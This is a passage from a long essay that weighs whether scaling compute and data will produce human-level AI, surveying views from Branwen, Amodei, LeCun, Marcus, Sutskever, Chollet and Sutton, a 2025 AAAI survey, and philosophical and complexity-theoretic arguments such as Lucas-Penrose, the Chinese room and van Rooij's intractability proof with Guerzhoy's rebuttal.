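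Most of the case for the strong version concerns what a network has to learn to predict text. Branwen measures the loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. An untrained network has a loss of eight bits. Learning how common each letter is brings the loss down to about five, and learning to spell brings it to three or four. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below three, and at around two the network's sentences begin to make sense.

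After that, further progress barely changes the average prediction error. For example, in a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream because she likes sweet things, a network that does not understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of error. The sentence is 73 characters long, so the mistake adds only about 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice it. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what a freezer does to ice cream, improves the average by even less. People predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen argues that the gap between a fluent network and a person consists largely of such mistakes, so a network would have to learn to reason to close it.

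He also explains why a network might learn a skill instead of memorising answers. Memorising is easier at first, because a network can store thousands of sums in the space a general procedure for addition would take. But a huge collection of text contains far more sums than the network can store, so after enough training the procedure predicts better and takes up less space. This is the most detailed version of the reply that training finds the program.

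Branwen had known the argument for years without believing it. "It feels too much like a magic trick," he writes. He thought perfect prediction might require understanding, but saw no guarantee that a real network would predict well enough to develop it. The network might need more text than exists, or have to be impossibly large, or keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because the method had kept working well past the point where he expected problems. He estimated that even a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would predict text worse than people do, and he did not claim to know what such a model could do.

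His 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which he annotated in 2025, lets us check some of his predictions. He was right that video generation would improve quickly, and he suggested that automated theorem proving might be about to take off. He wrongly expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He also expected continual learning to appear naturally once models kept training on new experience. By 2025 he thought research strongly supported this, but nobody was yet using it in practice.

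### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote down a similar idea in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, and called it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He still held it in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that clever techniques don't matter very much and listed seven things that do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two things that concern keeping the calculation numerically stable.

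Predicting the next token is one such goal, and earning rewards in reinforcement learning is another. Amodei said that Anthropic saw the same pattern in both, and that performance on a wide range of tasks rises steadily each time the length of reinforcement learning is multiplied. He also expects breadth of training to matter in both. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests and has been spreading to other work, and he thinks general skill will follow in the same way.

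Patel asked why a system with human-like learning would need so much practice. Amodei agreed that this is a puzzle, since models read trillions of tokens and people get by with far fewer words, but he guessed that the difference doesn't matter. Evolution has already shaped a person's brain at birth, while a network starts from random numbers, so training also has to do some of what evolution did for people.

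This answer is hard to reconcile with Moravec's point about the genome. A few billion bits cannot hold much knowledge of the world, and certainly far less than trillions of tokens contain. If evolution accounts for the difference, it may mostly have passed on a better way of learning, which is what many critics of scaling believe is missing.

Amodei gave a 90% chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He compared each such cluster of computers to 50 million Nobel Prize winners (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*). He expected AI to handle whole programming projects within a year or two, because a computer can check much of the work. He was less sure about tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

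In an earlier prediction, made in the first half of 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic and some of its customers, but he called it a weak test because AI can write most of the lines without doing most of an engineer's job.

Amodei's statements grew more urgent during 2026. In January he wrote that AI might be only a year or two away from building its own successors without human help. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the scaling laws would probably be enough to produce the country of geniuses. By September he was arguing that such rapid growth was a reason to slow down (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*, 2026). His company's value depends on these forecasts, which is a reason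 for some caution about them, although a call to slow down does not obviously serve its commercial interests.

### Cannell's model

Cannell tries to put brains and machines on one scale. His model of 2022 makes a system's general ability depend on the total computing it has done while learning:

performance ≈ P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each step of learning and T is the number of steps. For an animal, T depends on how long it takes to grow up. He ranked eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks by P, and thought the order matched their abilities well. Some of his figures are:

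| System | Total computing while learning (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

On this view, human intelligence comes mainly from a large primate brain and a long childhood. Cannell argues that the human line had too little time to evolve a new kind of brain after it split from other apes. Language then let each generation learn from all earlier ones, which made a modest biological difference look enormous.

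The ranking is suggestive, but it depends a lot on judgement. AlphaGo ranks above a lizard, but it can only play Go, and there is no agreed way to compare their intelligence. Long-finned pilot whales are also a problem, because they have about twice as many neurons as people in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Cannell answers that they mature faster and have less to learn from in the open ocean. He may be right, but enough explanations of that kind could make the model fit almost any animal.

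He gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032 and expected it to become feasible between 2026 and 2032. GPT-6 Astra was trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, almost a hundred times his figure for a human. If present networks learned as efficiently as brains, it should be far better than people at almost every kind of mental work, but it is far better at some kinds and unreliable at others. His formula assumes a flexible and efficient learning method, and that assumption now looks more doubtful than his arithmetic.

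### Does anyone think methods need no improvement?

None of these writers claims that more computing power would be enough without new methods. Moravec expected learning to replace hand-written programs, and the methods that won in Sutton's examples were themselves new. Cannell says that human-level AI may need new algorithms, just as GPT-3 was more than a larger version of earlier text predictors, but he thinks researchers have plenty of ideas and too little hardware to test them.

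Branwen and Amodei come closest to saying that computing power and data alone are enough. Branwen thought the older recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time, would probably also have worked with enough compute, and that the Transformer mostly made training cheaper. But he also called GPT-3's design obsolete and expected better ones. In his follow-up he credits the field's progress "almost entirely" to hardware "and making better use of hardware", and better use of hardware is an improvement in method. Amodei plays down technique more than anyone else here, yet his list includes the training goal and numerical stability, both matters of technique.

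Those unglamorous parts took years to get right. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), many optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters, were not good enough for large runs, and scaling became practical only when a better one, Adam, arrived. Developers also had to learn how to change the size of the adjustments during training and keep runs stable, and they had to build systems that could train at that scale.

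The scaling hypothesis, as its defenders state it, allows for a steady supply of improvements. In Branwen's strong version and in Amodei's, human-level AI needs no further conceptual breakthrough beyond the methods that made scaling possible. Moravec and Sutton take no position on whether it needs one, and Cannell thinks that needing one would make little difference to when human-level AI arrives.

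### If a new idea is needed after all

Scott Alexander makes a fuller case for Cannell's last point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Suppose that language models can never reach human level and that the field needs an advance as important as the Transformer. To guess how long that might take, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If t years have passed since the last such advance, a simple version of the rule is:

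chance of waiting more than x further years = t / (t + x)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of waiting more than three further years for another advance of that size is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that one will come within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. Some people who believe in language models expect human-level AI to take about that long anyway.

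The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next Transformer, and more than 48 for the next deep learning. It supports Alexander's argument that needing a new idea is no reason to dismiss human-level AI as remote, but it does not show that the idea will arrive soon. The wait would be longer if the field needed two or three such ideas in succession. Alexander thinks the formula is too cautious, because the number of researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems are beginning to help them.

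He adds that past breakthroughs mostly allowed scaling to continue after an older method had stopped making good use of extra compute. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they had set aside, before progress resumes where the old method stopped. *Will scaling work*, a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, gives the opposite judgement, that the path to AGI looks "much longer and more intractable" if scaling fails. Alexander's few months would be enough only if one of the ideas companies had set aside worked.

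## The case that scale must be joined by new ideas

Several of the people who doubt that scaling is enough helped create the technology that companies are scaling. They expect machines to reach human-level intelligence, and most of them work for organisations that are trying to build such machines. But they think present methods lack something important, and they disagree about what it is. This matters for Alexander's argument that a missing idea might cause only a short delay, because some of the proposed gaps look much harder to fill than others.

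### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which, according to Brown University (2026), has raised over $1 billion. The company is building world models, which predict what the world will be like after an action.

LeCun said in a lecture at Brown in April 2026 that a system with such a model can use it to plan. It would predict the results of several possible actions and carry out the one that ends nearest its goal. A person does something like this when carrying a full cup across a crowded room. LeCun thinks a language model has learned how people write about cups and crowds but lacks this kind of understanding of the world itself.

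To show why more text would not help, he compares a language model's reading with a small child's eyesight. 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives his figures. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

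sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child has therefore taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models, and that data shows how objects fall, break and roll. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees doesn't change from one second to the next. Leading developers also now train on images and video, not text alone.

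LeCun also objects to the way networks usually learn from video. A network that must predict every pixel of the next frame wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His design, JEPA, turns each frame into a compact summary and predicts the next summary, so it can ignore the leaves. He called pixel prediction a false problem in a conference talk that 雷峰网 covered in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* in September 2026.

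In an October 2026 study, LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model with the right data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026). This is evidence that size can matter less than the kind of data. But a model with a better internal picture can't necessarily plan a day's work, and no world model yet does nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models do.

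An older argument of his, from lectures in 2023, says that language models cannot stay on course in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from. For an answer of n tokens:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of error (e), a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.005%. Scaling might reduce e, but the chance of a correct answer would still fall towards zero as answers grew longer.

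The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. But reasoning models often notice and correct mistakes in their working, and they solve problems that take tens of thousands of tokens. This version of the argument is therefore much less convincing now than when it was first made.

In July 2026 LeCun was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in his company, he agrees that the models are useful but answers "Absolutely no" when asked if they will lead to human-level intelligence. He told an audience at Davos that language models had succeeded because "language is easy", and that the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive anywhere shows how little AI can do in the physical world (Fortune, 2026). Those examples are fair, but a machine could match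 people at mental work without being able to do everyday physical tasks.

### Reasoning beyond the training data

Gary Marcus has been making a different complaint since the 1990s. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who saw the examples would conclude that the output always matches the input, but the network learned to make the last digit 0 every time, so it got odd numbers wrong.

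More even numbers would not have helped, because the mistake is consistent with all of them. Marcus concluded that a mind needs a way to represent rules that hold for any value, including values it has never encountered. He has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules of that kind.

Scaling partly avoids this problem. A training set that covers more of the world leaves fewer cases outside it, and a model can seem to reason well simply because it has seen something similar. Marcus expects models to fail on the remaining cases, which nobody can list in advance.

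The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude, was a hard test for Marcus's position. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. He doubts that the success will carry over to medicine and business, which have nothing comparable.

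He is right that few fields have an automatic checker, and combining a neural network with a symbolic program is close to what he has recommended for years. His comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers legal questions. Human guidance also mattered less as the work went on. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

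Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he was OpenAI's chief scientist while it scaled its models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn from one task helps them far less with others than it would help a person.

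Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This extra training raises test scores without producing whatever the second student has.

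This would explain why a model can excel at contest mathematics and still make elementary mistakes in office work. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform the models. A few days later he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive within 5 to 20 years.

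### How much practice a machine needs

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles, built this concern into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but the main idea is roughly:

intelligence ≈ (skill gained × how unfamiliar the tasks are) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

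Chollet judges intelligence by how much skill a system gains relative to its experience. More training data increases both, so with enough data a developer can give a model almost any level of skill without making it more intelligent in this sense. Chollet's company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

Chollet has changed his view more than most of the critics. He welcomed OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, and during 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. He attributes the shorter estimate to a change of method, models that adapt while working on a problem, rather than to larger versions of the old models.

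People learn language from far less data than language models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears at most 100 million words by the age of 13. That is about 130 million tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 150,000 times as much, which would take a child around two million years to hear.

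*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists data efficiency among six research problems on which language models have made no progress. Games allow a cleaner comparison between humans and programs because both practise the same task. According to DeepMind, each version of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had up to 200 years of play before AlphaStar beat two professionals in 2018. A professional who plays ten hours a day for ten years gets 36,500 hours, or just over four years of continuous play. At 200 years, a version of AlphaStar had nearly 50 times as much practice. This figure excludes the play of the many other versions it improved by playing against, and the human games it studied first.

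The usual reply is the one Amodei gave, that evolution has already done much of the work, together with the point that people's senses have been teaching them since birth. Rough sizes for each source of information make it possible to test this:

| Source | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Words a child hears by age 13 | 0.4 gigabytes |
| Human genome | 0.75 gigabytes |
| Text for a large language model | 60,000–90,000 gigabytes |
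| What a child sees by age four | 115,000 gigabytes |

The table supports the earlier objection to Amodei, that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Evolution also cannot have prepared anyone for StarCraft or algebra. Sutskever made a similar argument to Patel. Evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and walking, he said, but they also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and neither existed until recently.

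Sight supplies enough data to fill the gap, but children born blind receive none of it. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in *Language and Experience* (1985) that blind children learn language much as sighted children do, and even use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. Touch and hearing still give them a lot of raw data, so the senses may well matter, but human-level intelligence cannot require LeCun's 115 terabytes of visual data.

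A better version of the reply compares an adult with a trained model. Both already have a general education, however inefficiently they got it, and the test is how quickly they learn something new. Language models since GPT-3 have often needed only a few examples in the prompt. The machine does far better on this comparison, and the latest ARC results support this. But the model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it.

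### Learning after training

That loss is central to Richard Sutton's criticism. Supporters of language models often cite his *Bitter Lesson*, but he told Patel in September 2025 that the models may turn out to be another example of the mistake it describes, because much of their ability comes from human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

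Sutton describes a learner that acts, compares what happens with what it expected, and adjusts itself, for as long as it exists. A language model in pretraining learns what a person would say next, which is different from learning what will happen next. More text would give it more records of what people did.

Reinforcement learning already answers part of this objection, since it gives models goals and adjusts them according to results. But Sutton replied to Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is different from learning how the world behaves. Reinforcement learning also ends before the model is put to work. In a chapter on robots, a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, also argues that a system that only reads or watches video learns which things go together, whereas one that can act can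 test what causes what (AAAI (2025)). The chapter adds that a body is one way to get this ability and may not be the only one.

Patel explains the practical problem by asking how one would teach the saxophone without continual learning. A student would try once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher would write down what went wrong, and the next student would read the notes and try to play well straight away. The notes could keep getting longer without any student learning to play.

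Continuing to train the model on new tasks can damage its old skills, because the same parameters store many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old training material, but that makes each update expensive. Updating a separate copy for every customer would cost even more, and any mistake or malicious instruction could become permanent.

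Enlarging the model does not address this. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten mental abilities, including the long-term storage of new memories. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for memory storage. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about their paper, argues that this missing ability makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. Both models scored zero because developers choose to freeze the parameters at release, so the scores are weak evidence that the problem is difficult. They do show no progress on it after two and a half years of larger and better models.

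Optimists expect long prompts to replace much of the need for models to learn on the job. A prompt of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading for a person. That is enough for a project's documents and may be enough for many kinds of work. But after three months, a new employee has worked about 500 hours, and much of what they have learned was never written down.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is closer to the optimists than the other critics are. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling to the maximum because it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* includes continual learning, a concern he shares with Sutton, and world models, a concern he shares with LeCun, among the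 items on his list.

Hassabis also sets an unusually high standard for human-level intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, he said that solving hard mathematical problems would not be enough and that AI would also have to come up with important conjectures of its own, which he called "much harder". Few competent people have done that, so his list of missing breakthroughs might be shorter under the ordinary definition of human level.

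### Is there one thing to scale?

The psychologist Steven Pinker questions the idea of general intelligence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he argued that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each suited to certain problems, and that people are wrong to imagine it as a single substance that a machine could have more and more of. On this view, scaling will improve the abilities that training rewards, but there is no reason to expect every other ability to improve as well.

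The uneven abilities of present models fit Pinker's view well, but it does not explain why larger language models have improved at so many things together, including translation, arithmetic and programming, when their developers trained them only to predict text. They seem to learn something general, even if it doesn't extend to everything.

LeCun said something similar in December 2025, when he called the idea of general intelligence nonsense because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He argued that no practical system can be equally good at everything, but that brains can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Pinker could accept this, since a brain that can in principle learn anything may still learn some things very badly.

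Pinker also wrote that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, "not by running an algorithm faster and faster". The need for such tests limits progress in medicine, where a trial may take years however fast the computer is. It matters much less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the testing. AI has advanced most in those two fields.

### What researchers thought in 2025

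The AAAI panel also surveyed the society's community, and 475 people took part. The survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the participants gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America.

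The question covered all current approaches, although people often quote the result as a verdict on language models. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether reasoning models, then only a few months old, counted as a current approach.

The 76% may also represent fewer people than it seems. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose public perceptions of AI and 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* warns that its respondents were self-selected. Of these, 79% thought public perception of AI did not match reality, so the topic may have attracted people already annoyed by exaggerated claims.

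Marcus would find support in the answers on reasoning. Nearly 62% of those who chose the topic thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at human level. The panel's list of weaknesses, as The Decoder summarised it, also matches the critics' concerns and includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning.

The survey does not show that researchers thought AGI was far away or impossible. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey of AI researchers a month later, in which 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Neither survey measures what researchers think after the advances of 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the scaling question since.

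## Whether any law bars computers from human-level intelligence

Taken literally, the light-speed analogy implies that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence, which is a stronger claim than most critics of scaling make. The analogy would hold only if some law limited machine intelligence the way relativity limits speed. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have proposed several candidates for such a law.

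### What an argument by analogy needs

An argument by analogy starts with two things that are alike in some known ways and concludes that they are alike in another. The known similarities don't justify that conclusion on their own, as an absurd example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that lines of the same length do too.

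In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for arguing by analogy that a new case has a property found in a familiar one. The two cases must share other observable properties, those shared properties must be causally connected to the inferred one in the familiar case, and the new case must not lack anything essential to the familiar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these requirements as too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and correctly suggested that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between the shared properties and this one.

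Paul Bartha's 2010 version is more flexible. It requires a clear connection in the familiar case, such as a cause or a mathematical proof, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. A critical difference between the two cases defeats the argument.

The light-speed analogy fails because it rests on an irrelevant similarity, that vehicles and computers have both improved enormously. A vehicle can't reach the speed of light because it has mass, and that would be true even if vehicles had never improved. To repair the analogy, someone would have to name a property of computers that prevents human-level intelligence in the way that mass prevents travel at the speed of light.

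*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists possible obstacles to human-level language in computers. Such language might be impossible for any computer to produce, or it might take an impractical amount of calculation. It might be impossible to learn from a practical amount of data, or too complicated for a language model to represent. It might also not be a computational process at all. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments, including LeCun's about world models, amount to the claim that human-level language can't be learned from a practical amount of data. If that claim is true, it limits only one way of building intelligent machines.

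### Gödel's theorem

The oldest mathematical candidate for such a law rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a program could apply. Gödel showed how to take any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic and write a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

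The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this rules out mechanical minds, and the physicist Roger Penrose has defended a similar argument since 1989. In outline:

1. Suppose that some program could do all the mathematics a human mathematician can.
2. The program is equivalent to a formal system, so there is a statement G that it cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something the program can't, which contradicts the supposition.

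The trouble is in step 3. G is true only if the system is consistent, and a program with all of a mathematician's abilities would be far too complicated for anyone to see at a glance that it is consistent. The mathematician can prove only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. Even experts misjudge consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

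People also have blind spots of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make him less intelligent than they are.

An intelligent program also does not have to be consistent. It can guess, make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do. Alan Turing told an audience in London in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

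*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to language models, including models combined with programs that check their work. It accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite formal system. In that case, the limit cannot keep machines below human level.

Penrose avoids this reply by denying that human reasoning is such a system. He thinks the brain does something no ordinary computer can imitate, and he looks for it in quantum effects inside nerve cells, governed by a theory of gravity that physicists have yet to find. If he is right, ordinary computers do face a physical barrier. But no experiment has found a brain process that a computer could not in principle imitate, and many physicists doubt that the delicate quantum states this requires could survive in warm tissue.

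Even then, it isn't clear how much human work the barrier would affect. Nearly all published mathematics fits within standard formal systems, so a machine that could never recognize that its own G is true might still do a mathematician's job.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to match the characters by shape and put together replies. The replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but the person in the room understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding, because the person does everything a computer does.

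The usual reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand any Chinese. Others suggested putting the program in a robot, so that cameras and limbs would connect its symbols to things in the world, but Searle thought this would only supply more symbols.

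The story also leaves out how much work the person would have to do. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would take more than 6,000 years to produce part of a single word. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the story persuades people because they imagine a program far simpler than one that could hold a conversation.

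Philosophers still disagree about this, but their disagreement does not limit what a computer can do. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and this report's definition of human-level intelligence requires only abilities of that kind. He also did not deny that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. Someone who reads "computers will never think as we do" as a claim about conscious understanding can accept Searle's conclusion and still expect a computer to do all the work of a lawyer or an engineer.

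### A proof that learning is intractable

A more recent candidate does concern performance, and it takes the form of a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they argue that nobody could find it by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

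In computer science, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, and intractable if no method does. Suppose the number of steps doubled with every extra bit in the description of a situation. A situation described in 90 bits, or about eleven typed characters, would then need about 10²⁷ steps, as many as in the largest training runs of 2026.

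van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. They call her problem AI-by-Learning:

**Given:** a number K and a way of drawing examples from D.

**Find:** a program A, no longer than K, for which, with probability at least δ(n),

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

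Here, s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in s. The left side is the probability that the program picks one of these human behaviours. |Bₛ| / |B| is the probability of doing so by chance, so the program only has to do better than chance by ε(n).

The margin can be tiny, and so can δ(n), the engineer's chance of finding such a program, as long as neither shrinks faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, people might show 10 of them, and n is 100. A random guess would succeed 1% of the time. With a margin of 1/n², the program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

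The other assumptions also favour the engineer. Her data contains no errors, a suitable program is certain to exist, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if her problem is intractable even under these assumptions, the real one must be at least as hard.

Their proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. The argument then goes as follows:

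1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a tractable learning method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

This would be a tractable way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in casual use but fails in a vast number of situations. They extend the conclusion to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, so building the mind piece by piece would not help.

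### The step in dispute

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it strings and labels that need not resemble anything people do. The method might learn from human behaviour and still fail on those strings. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

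According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring the method to work for any distribution. The proof then holds, but for the different problem of learning any pattern that a computer could efficiently generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can do this, given the usual assumptions. For example, the labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour has much more structure. People playing chess make legal moves, and people writing English mostly use English words.

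Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers can already do. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same steps would even show that no program could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

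This objection defeats the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not to have shown that it is learnable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to cover learning methods particularly suited to the task, as some networks are to photographs. No learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but developers need a method for only a small group of them.

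Finding some part of human behaviour that programs can't learn would not necessarily repair the argument, because other people might be unable to learn it too. For instance, if someone encrypts messages with a secret key, neither a program nor another person could predict the result without the key.

Similar results for other tasks have had little effect in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that it can be intractable to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output can fit a given set of examples. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters, because the result applies to the worst possible set of examples and the sets they use are evidently easier.

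The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related worry in 2000. When something changes, a person has to work out which of their many beliefs to revise, and doing this perfectly is intractable in general. But people manage imperfectly, forgetting and overlooking things and using rules of thumb, and a program may do the same.

Another problem with the proof is that it covers only a program that copies what people would do, whereas human-level intelligence means doing mental work about as well as a competent person. A program could keep accounts well without making the same choices or mistakes as a human accountant.

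### Heat and the speed of light

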